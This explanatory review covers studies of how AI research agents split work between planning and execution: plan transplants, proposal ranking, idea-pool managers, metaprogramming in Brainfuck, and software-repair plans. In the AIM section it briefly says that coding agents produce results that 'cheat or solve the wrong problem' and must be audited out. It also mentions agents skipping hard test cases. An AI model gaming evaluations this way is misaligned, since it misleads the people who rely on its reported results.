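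Both agents started with a lot of knowledge about these tasks. The team had removed the datasets' names, but Astra could identify 22 of the 24 from the documentation, and Luna 18. On the 16 best-known datasets, the plans written without data came within 8 to 12 points of Astra's own designs. On the eight less familiar ones, they fell 27 to 30 points short. Published research on a machine therefore seems to help an agent plan, but it helped both agents about equally.

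### What a tuned plan already contains

Working with the data raised Astra's score by 14.7 points and Luna's by 5.0, when each agent's ordinary run is compared with its own plan written in advance. Astra led Luna by 3.5 points without the data and 13.2 with it, so 9.7 points, nearly three-quarters of the lead, came from Astra gaining more from the data. With the repeat runs, the lead without the data is 6.2 points, and about half of the total lead came from the data.

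This makes it harder to interpret the 9.25 points that the Shapley calculation gives to the plan. Learning from data requires both choosing a direction and implementing it, and a plan written at the end records the results of both. For example, Astra found the exponents in the milling-cutter plan by writing code that tried different values and produced a reliable result.

As the first section explained, a bug can make a planner drop a good idea. If this happened to Luna, its plan would contain only the simpler design it delivered instead. When Astra then implemented that plan and scored no better than Luna, the whole loss would look like bad planning, although a coding mistake caused it. The identical predictions show that Luna coded many of its final designs correctly, but not whether it coded its abandoned attempts correctly.

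There is some indirect evidence that Luna chose simpler designs because it had trouble building complicated ones. The team ranked all the plans by how demanding they were, based on features of the original code such as its length, the number of models and the outside packages it needed. Of Astra's 58 designs, 32 were in the most demanding third, compared with 6 of Luna's. Luna also had inconsistent results with Astra's plans. An agent that finds complicated designs hard to build will tend to choose simple ones, just as the planner that Si and colleagues trained learned to propose ideas that its executor could complete. But Luna may also have preferred simple designs for other reasons.

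Other results suggest that judgment mattered more than the ability to run many experiments. Two standard programs that automatically search for a good model scored 11.6 and 13.5 with the baseline's inputs, and 18.7 after the team gave them a set of general-purpose signal features, still far below Luna's 31.0. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these programs got shortened recordings and a limited number of training examples. Giving the agents specialist software didn't help either: scores fell by an average of 0.7 points across 15 combinations of agents and toolkits.

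The team could separate the two explanations by combining the transplant with TasteVal's approach. Astra would choose every experiment from the start while Luna wrote all the code, and then the two would swap roles. If Luna's score rose nearly to Astra's under Astra's direction, Astra's advantage would come from choosing and interpreting experiments. If it stayed near 37, Luna's coding would be limiting the search as well as the final implementation.

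The agents also learned patterns that came from the datasets and not the machines. In a dataset on building ventilation units, the people who collected the data had introduced faults in all the units on the same schedule, so the time of a recording was enough to predict a fault. Most of the large models found this pattern, and agents passed it on in their plans. When the team shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores as high as 86 fell to about 18 or less. Two other datasets had similar but subtler patterns.

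This is a weakness if the aim is to measure useful research, since a shortcut like this would fail in a real building. The shortcut has little effect on the comparison of planners. Without the three datasets, Astra's tuned plans scored 6.1 points higher than Luna's when Luna implemented them and 11.6 points higher when Astra did. Astra's advantage on plans written without data rose to about 2.5 points.

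### An executor that can't carry out the plan

Many factories can't send their data to an outside company, so a model that runs on a local workstation would be useful to them. The team tested two such open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4, and gave Qwen the plans that Astra and Luna had exchanged.

| Qwen3.6 works from | Runs that deliver a working program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 57% | 12.6 |
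| Luna's plans | 53% | 14.7 |
| Astra's plans | 32% | 9.3 |
| Astra's simplified plans | 31% | 9.6 |

The better plans made Qwen deliver less often. The percentages for no plan, Luna's plans and Astra's original plans each come from 116 runs, and a fall from 57% to 32% is too large to be chance. The fall in the score is less certain, because two identical runs of Qwen differed by 7.5 points. With Astra's plans, about two-thirds of the runs ran out of time after Qwen got stuck on code, software packages and repeated repairs.

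The team read 100 failed runs in full. Half were progressing too slowly, often because one training command used up most of the time or because Qwen adjusted its methods before it had a working version. A third repeated the same mistake, nearly always because Qwen never worked out how the evaluator would call its program. Of the runs that timed out, 45% had never submitted anything for checking. A better idea can't fix these failures of implementation and time management.

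Replacing Luna with Qwen as the weaker executor cuts the plan's share of the score gap from 70% to 12%, with the same planners and tasks. Qwen scores 14.7 with Luna's plans and Astra scores 44.2 with its own, a gap of 29.5 points. Switching to Astra's plans before changing the executor lowers the score by 5.4 points, while switching afterward raises it by 12.7. The plan's Shapley credit is the average of these two changes, 3.65 points, or 12% of the gap. Qwen's scores are noisy, so the 12% is approximate, but the share would be only 22% even if Astra's plans had not lowered Qwen's score.

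Chen and colleagues describe this threshold with a formula from reliability engineering, which predicts whether a component will break from its strength and the stress on it:

$$\bar{S} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - c}{\sigma}\right) Q$$

Here *θ* is the executor's capability, *c* is how demanding the design is, *σ* is the spread of both, and *Q* is the design's score if completed. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the difference between capability and demand into a probability of completion. If the executor is far more capable than the design requires, this probability is close to 1 and the score depends only on the design. If capability and demand are about equal, the probability is close to one half, and the same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

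The formula accounts for most of the results with Astra and Luna. Luna's designs are easy enough for both agents, so it hardly matters which one executes them. Astra's designs are worth more but are harder, so Luna gets only part of their value when it executes them. Because the two factors multiply, a better design helps a more capable executor more, which is the interaction in the crossed table.

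The formula works less well for Qwen. It assumes that a completed design has the same value whichever agent completes it, and the team concludes that capability improves the chance of completing a design but not the quality of the result. Their evidence is that on folds where Qwen delivered a program both with and without Astra's plans, its scores differed by only about one point. But if Qwen had built Astra's designs, it should have scored much higher than with its own, unless Astra's designs offered no advantage on most of these folds. That may be the case, because the comparison leaves out every fold where the plan was too hard for Qwen.

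Qwen also delivered about 98 working programs from Astra's and Luna's plans together, but only 23 reached the plan author's result. That count leaves out folds where the comparison is uninformative, such as those where both larger models scored 100, so the true proportion is higher. A working program may still implement the plan incorrectly. On the milling-cutter plan, Qwen came within a tenth of a point of Astra's score in one run and delivered a program worse than the baseline in the other.

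It is also unclear what makes a plan demanding. Qwen delivered a working program on only one run in five when the plan was in the most demanding third. But the simplified plans removed several features the team used to rank plans, and Qwen did no better with them. The number of exact steps may matter more than the number of models or packages. Gemma 4 would be a useful comparison. When it chose its own designs, it delivered a working program on 56 of 58 folds but scored only 16.5. It seems able to implement its designs, so its weakness may be the designs themselves, and good plans might help it more than they helped Qwen.

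Small models can succeed with a strong model's plan. In software repair, *DCAS* found that a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter open-weight coder by 15%. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) likewise reports that a strong planner can be nearly as effective with a much smaller coder. Whether a better plan helps a weak executor probably depends on the task as well as the model. A plan in *DCAS* is a short list of steps for fixing existing software, while Qwen had to build an entire analysis to exact specifications within two hours.

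### How far the results extend

The study covers a field where implementation is unusually easy for a strong model. Astra took a median of 12 minutes to implement one of Luna's plans, compared with 42 minutes for an ordinary run. Only 6 of Astra's own 58 designs used a neural network, and most of the 58 could be described in a few hundred words. Changes to how a language model trains are harder to specify and build, as GPT-5's many failures with Sonnet 4.5's GRPO ideas suggest, so the executor's share of the credit would probably be larger there.

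The two-hour limit also affects where the threshold lies. When Qwen worked without a plan, doubling the time cut its failures from 23 to 12 out of 58 but didn't improve its average score. The team didn't test Astra's plans with more time, but a slow executor might complete many more of them in a day.

Astra and Luna come from the same developer, which the team saw as an advantage because the two models probably share much of their training and differ mainly in capability. But shared training could also make each model's plans easier for the other to follow. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), a study of code for Nvidia GPUs, found that plans from strong models helped weaker ones more when both belonged to the same family. Luna's 5.8-point gain may therefore be larger than a model from another company would get. Shared training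 could also explain why the two agents' plans were so similar in value before the agents saw the data. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had already run on the benchmark, so adding them to the transplant would be fairly simple.

Astra wrote up all the designs that the agents exchanged, including Luna's. Chen and colleagues argue that this should have made the plans easier for Astra to implement, yet Astra still fell to Luna's level. This argument works well for Luna's plans but is less convincing for Astra's. Astra's designs were more complicated and had to fit into the same 900 characters, so their write-ups probably left out more. Astra might fill those gaps with its original choices, while Luna would have to guess. Some of the 7.4 points that seem to reflect Astra's better execution could then come from design choices missing from the write-ups. The team could check this by having a third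 model write the plans, or by allowing longer plans for the complicated designs.

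## Choosing which proposed experiments to run

The plans in the transplant recorded the design each agent kept, not the ideas it considered and dropped. Choosing a direction requires both producing good candidates and picking among them, and a planner can be good at one but poor at the other.

Suppose two agents each propose five experiments and can afford to run one. Agent A's proposals would score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and it runs the one that scores 40. Agent B's would score 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, and it also runs the one that scores 40. An end-to-end evaluation gives both agents 40, but the score has two parts:

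$$y_{\text{chosen}} = \bar{y} + (y_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{y})$$

The average score of all the agent's proposals, *ȳ*, measures how good its candidates are. The term in brackets, the *selection advantage*, measures how well the agent picked. Agent A's proposals average 30, and it gained 10 points by picking, out of a possible 20. Agent B's proposals average 40, and it gained nothing by picking. To calculate these figures, an experimenter has to run the eight proposals that the agents rejected as well as the two they chose.

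### Running all 415 proposals

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), an executor attempted every proposal, including those the planner ranked last. The planners were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI; Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic; and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. Each received a natural language processing paper and its code, and chose its own question to study. All seven papers had appeared since August 2026, so the agents had little follow-up work to copy.

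The agent searched the literature and proposed five small experiments that could each run on one GPU in 45 minutes. For each one it registered a hypothesis, a method and a numerical threshold for success. After finalizing the five, it estimated the probability that each would pass its threshold and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Every model did this once per paper as a single agent and once as a team of copies, in which two proposers wrote drafts, a critic commented and a lead settled on five. One of the 84 planned sets is missing because Anthropic's system refused the requests, leaving 83 sets and 415 experiments.

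Either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then implemented each experiment without seeing its rank, its forecast or the name of the model that proposed it. The same model implemented all five experiments in a set. A second machine reran the finished code to check whether the result passed the threshold.

Three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) audited the results. Kanke calls an experiment *sound* if most auditors agreed that it followed its plan and that its evidence was valid, and *valuable* if their median rating was at least 2 out of 3. An experiment is *new* if two models searched the literature and neither found close prior work.

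Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. An idea counted as non-obvious if at least two of three model reviewers judged that few or no researchers in the area would list it as a follow-up. About a quarter of the 415 experiments checked a claim in the paper, two-thirds built on the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight sets of experiments from the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

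The same two executors ran every planner's experiments, so large differences between models mostly reflect their proposals. The four larger models averaged about three sound, valuable and new experiments in each set of five, while Luna and Muse Spark averaged about one. Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but they gave a clear answer about half as often (38% against 74%). In the plan transplant, Astra and Luna wrote plans of similar value before seeing any data, but the transplant gave them the problem and the measure of success. Here they had to choose a question that a small experiment could answer, which seems to be harder for the smaller model.

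Teams produced 0.71 more good experiments per set than single agents, but the interval for this difference includes zero. Teams also cost more, about $24 per set compared with $15 for single agents.

### First choices and forecasts

In 38% of sets, the agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote first did nearly as well. The ranking's advantage over it was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, so the ranking may add nothing or a useful amount. The top-ranked and first-written experiments were the same in 47% of sets.

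Even the agents' advantage over a random pick may partly reflect a preference for safe experiments that they share with the auditors. Agents tended to write their obvious ideas first, and 61% of the experiments they wrote first matched a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. Their top choices passed the threshold 47% of the time and their bottom choices 29%. The auditors also ranked obvious experiments and successful ones higher. The agents' first choices did no better than random picks on the stricter test of being sound, valuable and new.

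The agents ranked experiments by how worth pursuing they were, while the auditors ranked them by the evidence each one produced. A risky experiment can be worth trying and still end inconclusively, so even a very good planner would not always match the auditors. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the order.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

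$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the agent gave, and *o* is 1 if the experiment passed its threshold and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192. Forecasting the average pass rate from the other six papers for every experiment scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts did contain information. But a fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five written plans, did about as well. The agents' score was better by 0.006, with an interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

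Reading the code and literature gave the agent no measurable advantage in forecasting. This is partly because the study required each plan to be detailed enough for another model to build the experiment. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that the written description of an idea seemed to contain most of what a forecaster could use.

Forecast accuracy differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Luna's experiments passed 29% of the time, so always forecasting 29% would have scored about 0.21. Luna's own forecasts scored 0.251, which is worse. Astra's forecasts of its own experiments scored 0.120, which is better than the 0.16 it would have scored by always forecasting its 20% pass rate.

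A pass rate is a poor measure of research taste, because the agent sets its own threshold. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually applied a strict test, requiring the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. For one paper, four sets tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis, but the three sets with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed and the one with a threshold of 8 failed.

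### Model auditors and failed runs

No human researcher checked these labels, and two of the three auditors were also planners and executors in the study. Kanke tested the auditors by having another model insert a defect into copies of ten finished experiments. The auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals. This is encouraging, but all ten experiments came from one paper, and catching an inserted defect is easier than judging whether a finding matters.

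The auditors agreed with each other moderately on research value and poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between pairs of auditors ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 on value and from 0.09 to 0.32 on faithfulness. Agreement between the novelty judges was 0.27. Opus 5.5 judged 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from earlier work, while GPT-6.1 Sol judged 298 distinct. The total of 194 therefore depends heavily on which models judged the experiments, and a panel of human experts might have reached a quite different number.

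Failed executions had a smaller effect. Three of the 415 experiments never produced a result, and the auditors found another 43 unsound. If all 46 had worked and had also been valuable and new, the total would have risen from 194 to 240 (58%), so most of the shortfall comes from the proposals. But some planners probably lost credit because of their executor, since the auditors rejected 18% of Opus 5.5's implementations, compared with 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

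Bad implementation also affects the test of how well agents choose experiments. The auditors gave low ranks to experiments with invalid evidence, so an agent whose first choice was badly coded appears to have chosen poorly. About one experiment in nine failed or was unsound, so this probably lowered the 38% figure slightly. An improved study could have both executors implement every proposal and keep the better result, which would take about twice as much execution.

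### What a better pick is worth

The experiments in rTaste have no common score, so the study can't show how much an agent would gain by choosing better experiments. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured that gain by changing only the selection step and keeping the rest of the agent fixed. The agent, AIRA-dojo, builds a machine-learning solution by repeatedly modifying its best version so far. It worked on 20 tasks from published papers, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU per run.

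At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate changes, complete with code, and ran one. The standard agent in effect picks at random. In one alternative, a language model compared pairs of candidates in a knockout tournament and could see the scores of earlier solutions. In another, the model could first run small pilot experiments for five minutes, which counted toward the 24 hours. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, both wrote the candidates and picked among them, so the gains did not come from adding a stronger model.

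For comparison, Foster and colleagues also ran every candidate and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra computing against the agent. This shows roughly how much perfect picking would add. The score is 0 for the worst result any agent got and 1 for the best published result.

| How the agent picks a candidate | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
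| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| A model reads the candidates | 0.711 | 42% |
| A model reads them and runs pilots | 0.729 | 70% |
| Run all candidates, keep the best | 0.748 | 100% |

Models therefore picked much better than chance here, in contrast to the weak results in rTaste, but the tasks are very different. AIRA-dojo's candidates were changes to one solution with one measure of success, and the model could see how earlier versions had scored. The agents in rTaste compared five different research questions before they had any results. They had also already filtered their ideas down to five, which left less to gain from ranking them.

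The statistical evidence for the improvement is weaker than the table suggests. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either kind of picker beat a run without one about 59% of the time, with intervals starting at 50.7% and 50.2%. Because the two pickers did almost equally well, it is unclear whether the pilots improved the final result, although they clearly helped the model pick. In a separate test on pairs of past solutions, three frontier models that only read the candidates chose the better one 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of pilots.

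Always picking the candidate with the best immediate score would have raised the score by only 0.064, still 0.25 short of the best published results. Closing that gap would take better candidates, better code or a longer search. The 0.064 may understate the value of picking well, because a candidate that scores worse at first can lead to a better solution later.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate direction choice from implementation. Each candidate was code, so a picker could succeed by avoiding bugs rather than recognizing good ideas. Foster and colleagues found that the model chose more accurately when its reasoning mentioned whether the code was correct. Showing the picker only the written plans would reveal how much of the gain comes from judging ideas.

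### Managing a pool of ideas

AIRA-dojo compares candidates only within a single step. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system that keeps a growing pool of ideas and decides which ones to test over a whole project. One of its tasks is to speed up a C program for attention, a central calculation in language models, on an ordinary processor. The system starts with about ten ideas and repeats these steps:

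1. A language model sorts the ideas into two to five groups, such as memory layout or faster arithmetic. It then ranks the groups, and the untested ideas within each group, by how promising they look.
2. The model assigns ideas to several coding agents that work in parallel. For each agent it decides whether to *exploit* a group that has done well or *explore* a neglected one, and then makes the same choice among the ideas in that group.
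3. Each coding agent implements its idea and can test its code up to 12 times.
4. An auditor discards results that cheat or solve the wrong problem. If the code is valid but does something other than the assigned idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code, so that the score belongs to what actually ran.
5. The model records lessons from the results and adds new ideas, by refining a good one, combining two, repairing a failure or starting afresh. It then decides how many coding agents to use in the next round.

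Choi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the attention task. A score of 50 means the program is as fast as a human-written reference, and higher scores mean it is faster.

| Version of AIM | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.5 |
| No explicit choice to explore or exploit | 89.2 |
| Fixed schedule of five rounds with five agents | 88.1 |
| No auditor | 87.6 |
| No grouping or ranking of ideas | 85.9 |

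Every version used the same coding agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had the same limit of 300 test runs and six hours. The drops therefore come from how the system managed its ideas and results. The auditor is a partial exception, because it also decides which programs may count toward the final score.

The drops are hard to tell from chance because each method had only three runs. The largest drop, 4.6 points, is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, since the full system's score has a standard error of 0.8 and the version without grouping or ranking has one of 2.7. The score fell in all four comparisons, but they all use the same three runs of the full system, so if those runs happened to be lucky, every drop would look too large.

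The type of grouping may matter. Replacing the model's grouping with automatic clustering of ideas by text similarity lowered the score to 83.4, below the version with no grouping, but the scores with clustering varied widely between runs (a standard error of 2.8).

The attention task is probably a favorable one for AIM. The system beat ScientistOne, the strongest competing system, by 4.3 points on this task and by an average of 0.9 on the other four tasks in the same category. ScientistOne uses the same kind of idea generator and the same coding agent, so the comparison comes close to isolating how a system manages its ideas. Choi and colleagues then repeated it with Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent for both systems. Averaging their results over the five tasks gives a small crossed design:

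| | Gemini-based coding agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| ScientistOne | 65.4 | 64.5 |

Changing the idea manager moved the average by 1.6 points with one coding agent and 0.9 with the other. Changing the coding agent moved it by 1.5 points with AIM and 0.9 with ScientistOne. The two choices therefore had similarly small effects. With Claude Code, AIM's lead on the attention task shrank to 2.9 points, which is less than the standard error of ScientistOne's score (3.5).

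AIM also doesn't show how good its picks were, because it never runs the ideas it rejects. Choi and colleagues compared the model's ranking of the groups with the groups' later scores and found an average rank correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence of foresight, because there are at most five groups in a round and the model had already seen earlier scores from many of them. In one round of a task about choosing training data, the idea the model ranked first of six in its group scored 0.119, while one it ranked fifth scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far. The system tested the lower-ranked idea only because it had set aside one coding agent to explore.

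### How different the candidates should be

Choi and colleagues also calculated when it pays to try many different directions. Suppose a task has *K* possible directions, of which *G* are good enough to compete for the best result. A planner that tries *C* different directions finds at least one good one with probability

$$P = 1 - \binom{K-G}{C} \Big/ \binom{K}{C}$$

If 2 of 20 directions are good, trying five gives a 45% chance of finding one, and trying ten gives 76%. If 10 of the 20 are good, five tries find one 98% of the time, and the planner would do better to spend the rest of its budget refining what it has. The formula assumes the planner can't tell good directions from bad ones in advance and the executor implements each one faithfully. A planner with any skill at picking would need fewer tries for the same chance of success.

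Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested the value of variety directly. They first analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, the collection of past machine-learning competitions that Bansal and colleagues also used. The runs covered six language models and two scaffolds. For each agent, they looked at the types of model that it planned to train in its first few ideas and measured their variety with *Shannon entropy*:

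$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of ideas that use a given type of model. An agent scores 0 if it always proposes the same type, 1 if it splits its ideas equally between two types, and 2 if it splits them equally among four.

Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, which MLE-bench awards for matching the top human competitors. The agents fell into two clusters. The three stronger language models tried an average of 3.5 types of model in their first five ideas, and the three weaker ones tried 2.8. A stronger language model probably has more varied ideas and also writes better code, so we can't conclude from this correlation that variety caused the medals.

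Audran-Reiss and colleagues then ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 tasks with ten runs each. They changed only the instructions, telling the agent to aim for similar ideas instead of different ones. As intended, the agent tried less variety, using at most two types of model on 70% of tasks, up from 40%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and by 8.4 with another.

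This is much better evidence that the choice of candidates affects the result, because the language model that wrote the code stayed the same. However, besides changing the variety of ideas, the new instructions dropped the original request for one simple idea, two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. The agent may have won fewer medals because it no longer tried anything advanced, or because it no longer began with something simple that was sure to run. Keeping the request for different levels of complexity and changing only whether the ideas should be similar would isolate the effect of variety.

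## Supplying the plan and testing only the implementation

The experiments on picking ideas changed how a system chose its direction and mostly kept the coder the same. The reverse design supplies a fixed plan, so a failure points to the implementation if the plan is sound and complete.

Replicating a published paper suits this approach because its authors have already chosen the question, method and experiments. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, cite PaperBench, a benchmark that grades agents on such replications, and point out that it tests many skills at once over a long task. An agent that fails may have misread the method, guessed a missing setting wrongly or run out of time. Their own, much narrower experiment uses short problems that models solve almost perfectly in Python and requires solutions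 in rarely used programming languages.

### Easy problems in strange languages

The two most informative languages are Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, only eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255. Even adding two integers requires reading them digit by digit, carrying, and printing the answer one character at a time. In Befunge-98, the commands lie on a grid and the program can run through them in any direction. A public code collection has roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files.

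Each agent worked through 80 problems per language in a fixed order. It could test its programs any number of times and submit up to three attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if one attempt passed all six hidden tests. Files carried over from one problem to the next, so agents could reuse their code.

The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, rarely wrote Brainfuck by hand. Opus wrote its first three programs directly, but its 1,884-character program for adding two integers failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that generates Brainfuck code, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed, and kept using the library for later problems. Opus solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

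When Sharma and colleagues banned generated code, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. The ban also removed the agents' access to the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing a convenient way to test. Still, the drop is large enough to make the generator strategy a good candidate for a plan to give weaker agents.

### The same strategy as text and as code

Three weaker agents received the strategy in two forms. The first was a guide of several hundred words, condensed from Opus's reasoning and containing no code. It told the agent to write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code, give every variable a fixed cell, store numbers as rows of decimal digits, and repair the generator when a test fails instead of editing its output.

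The second form was the same guide plus a small folder of helper code, mostly from Opus. For Brainfuck, the helpers kept track of the position in memory, reserved cells, did decimal arithmetic and printed numbers. The folder contained no solved problems or test answers. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved. Without help, Opus solved 64 in each language.

| Language and agent | No help | Text | Text and library |
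|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Befunge-98, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Befunge-98, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |

The text changed scores by −1 to 4 problems. Most of these changes are noise, since repeat runs of the same agent differed by at most two problems, though GPT-5.4 mini may have gained a little. Adding the library raised Sonnet's score from 12 to 64 on Brainfuck and GPT-5.4 mini's from 15 to 64 on Befunge-98.

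Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini struggled mainly to build the reusable code that the idea requires. Both did well once they had that code, and if they had mainly lacked the idea, the written strategy should have helped. The logs support this. Weaker agents usually accepted the written strategy and often wrote a generator, but the generator produced wrong code, or the agent skipped difficult test cases or went back to patching the output by hand. Haiku failed even with the library, so it apparently couldn't combine working parts into a solution.

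More testing did not make up for failing to build the right tools. When the number of test runs allowed per problem was raised from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom in both.

A simple model shows how far the conclusion reaches. Suppose an agent solves a problem only if it has the right approach, with probability *a*, and can also build it, with probability *b*:

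$$P(\text{solve}) = a \times b$$

Written advice can raise *a* but not *b*. If *b* is 0.1, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 increases the success rate from 5% to 10%. If *b* is 0.8, the same change in *a* increases it from 40% to 80%. Advice therefore does little for an agent that implements ideas badly, whether or not it already had the idea.

Sonnet should have had the right approach when given the text, so its 12 solved Brainfuck problems put *b* at about 0.15. It also solved 12 without the text, which suggests that it already had the idea. GPT-5.4 mini's counts of 5 and 8 are too small to tell whether it did too. The experiment shows that the idea alone was not enough for either agent, but gives less evidence about how often they had it without the text.

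The team never tested the library without the text, though that test would be hard to interpret because a folder of generator code reveals the strategy. The text told agents to test carefully before "the single hidden submission", although the rules allowed three. An agent that took this literally may have submitted only once, which could hide a small benefit.

The Befunge-98 result is also hard to explain as a lack of building blocks, because the helper code for that language was only a simulator that runs Befunge-98 programs, and the agents could already run programs as often as they wanted. The simulator may have helped because an agent can call it from its own scripts, change it to show what happens at each step, or read its code as an exact definition of the language. If so, GPT-5.4 mini gained 49 problems mainly from better testing. The simulator would still have helped with implementation,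 but in a different way from the Brainfuck library.

### Plans that helped as text

Text was enough in the software-repair study *DCAS*, where the coder, Qwen3-Coder-30B running in Claude Code, tried to fix 500 real faults in Python projects.

| Who wrote the plan | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The coder itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% |
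| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Of the 15 percentage points that Sonnet's plans added, 5.4 come from writing any plan and 9.6 from having Sonnet write it instead of the coder. With 500 faults, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 9.6 points are unlikely to be chance. The large Qwen model's plans beat the coder's own by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

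The study emphasizes that Sonnet beat Opus, the more capable model, and suggests that Opus's plans may require more skill than a small coder has. This is plausible, but the gap is only 2 to 4 points and may be noise. Opus has two scores because the team ran it once with every internal call going to Opus and once with Claude Code allowed to send some calls to smaller models.

The plans may also include some of the repair work. A planner had up to 500 turns to explore the project without changing any code, and the coder then had 100 turns to make the repair. Finding the faulty part of a large project is often much of the job, and if the plan identifies that part, the coder only has to edit it. The coder also had up to 500 turns when it wrote its own plans, so this doesn't bias the comparison with Sonnet, but it may explain some of the 5.4 points the coder gained by planning for itself.

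The coder could also learn much of what the external plans provided. The team trained it on 576 successful repairs by another model, GLM-4.7, each consisting of a plan and then the repair work. It then fixed 55.8% of the faults using its own plans, close to the 57.8% it had reached with Sonnet's. The training may have improved its coding as well as its planning, so the gain can't be attributed to planning alone.

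The other favourable case is *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, which tests plans for speeding up *kernels*, the small programs that run on a GPU. The researchers saved the programs that one model had produced during a long search and had other models rewrite them. Every model started from the same saved programs, so early luck in the search could not affect the comparison. A planner read reports from a debugger, a code analyser and a speed profiler, and wrote a plan for each program. The coder had up to five attempts and succeeded if any of them produced correct results.

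When the reports were available, planning in a separate step helped the two weaker models even when they wrote the plans themselves. It raised the share of successful rewrites by 21 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, as a simple average over the eight stages of the search. Without the reports, a separate planning step made results worse.

Plans from two stronger models then raised the weaker models' success further, though the study plots these gains without giving a single figure for them. The guided models generally still did worse than the models that wrote the plans. DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes did better than the model that guided it, mainly because it followed the plan cautiously and broke fewer programs, while the stronger models took more risks to gain speed.

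A control experiment shows that the content of the plan mattered. Replacing the plans with empty boilerplate of the same length and format mainly hurt the weaker models. Giving the planner reports about the wrong program made every model do worse.

### How much work is left

The executor's general ability can't explain why text helped in two studies but not in the third. On the benchmark that *DCAS* uses, Sonnet 4.6 has a published score of 79.2%, compared with 42.8% for the small Qwen coder. Yet the Qwen coder benefited from a written plan, while Sonnet, working in Brainfuck, did not. The studies also differ in what the text covered and how much work it left to the executor.

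| | Unfamiliar languages | Software repair | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the text | One guide for all 80 problems | One plan per fault | One plan per program |
| Starting point | Nothing | A project with a fault | A program to improve |
| Work left to the executor | A code generator, then every solution | Edits to existing code | A rewrite of one program |
| Effect of the text | Almost none | 15 points with the best planner | Higher success in the weaker models |

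The most likely explanation is how much work remained after the plan was supplied. A repair plan can settle nearly all the hard parts of a repair, since the remaining edits are in Python and the rest of the project already works. The Brainfuck guide settled the approach but left almost all the difficult work, and one weak part in the generator spoils every solution that uses it. The library left much less to do, and results improved.

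The plan transplant fits this pattern, since Astra's plans left a complete analysis to build and helped Luna but not the small Qwen3.6.

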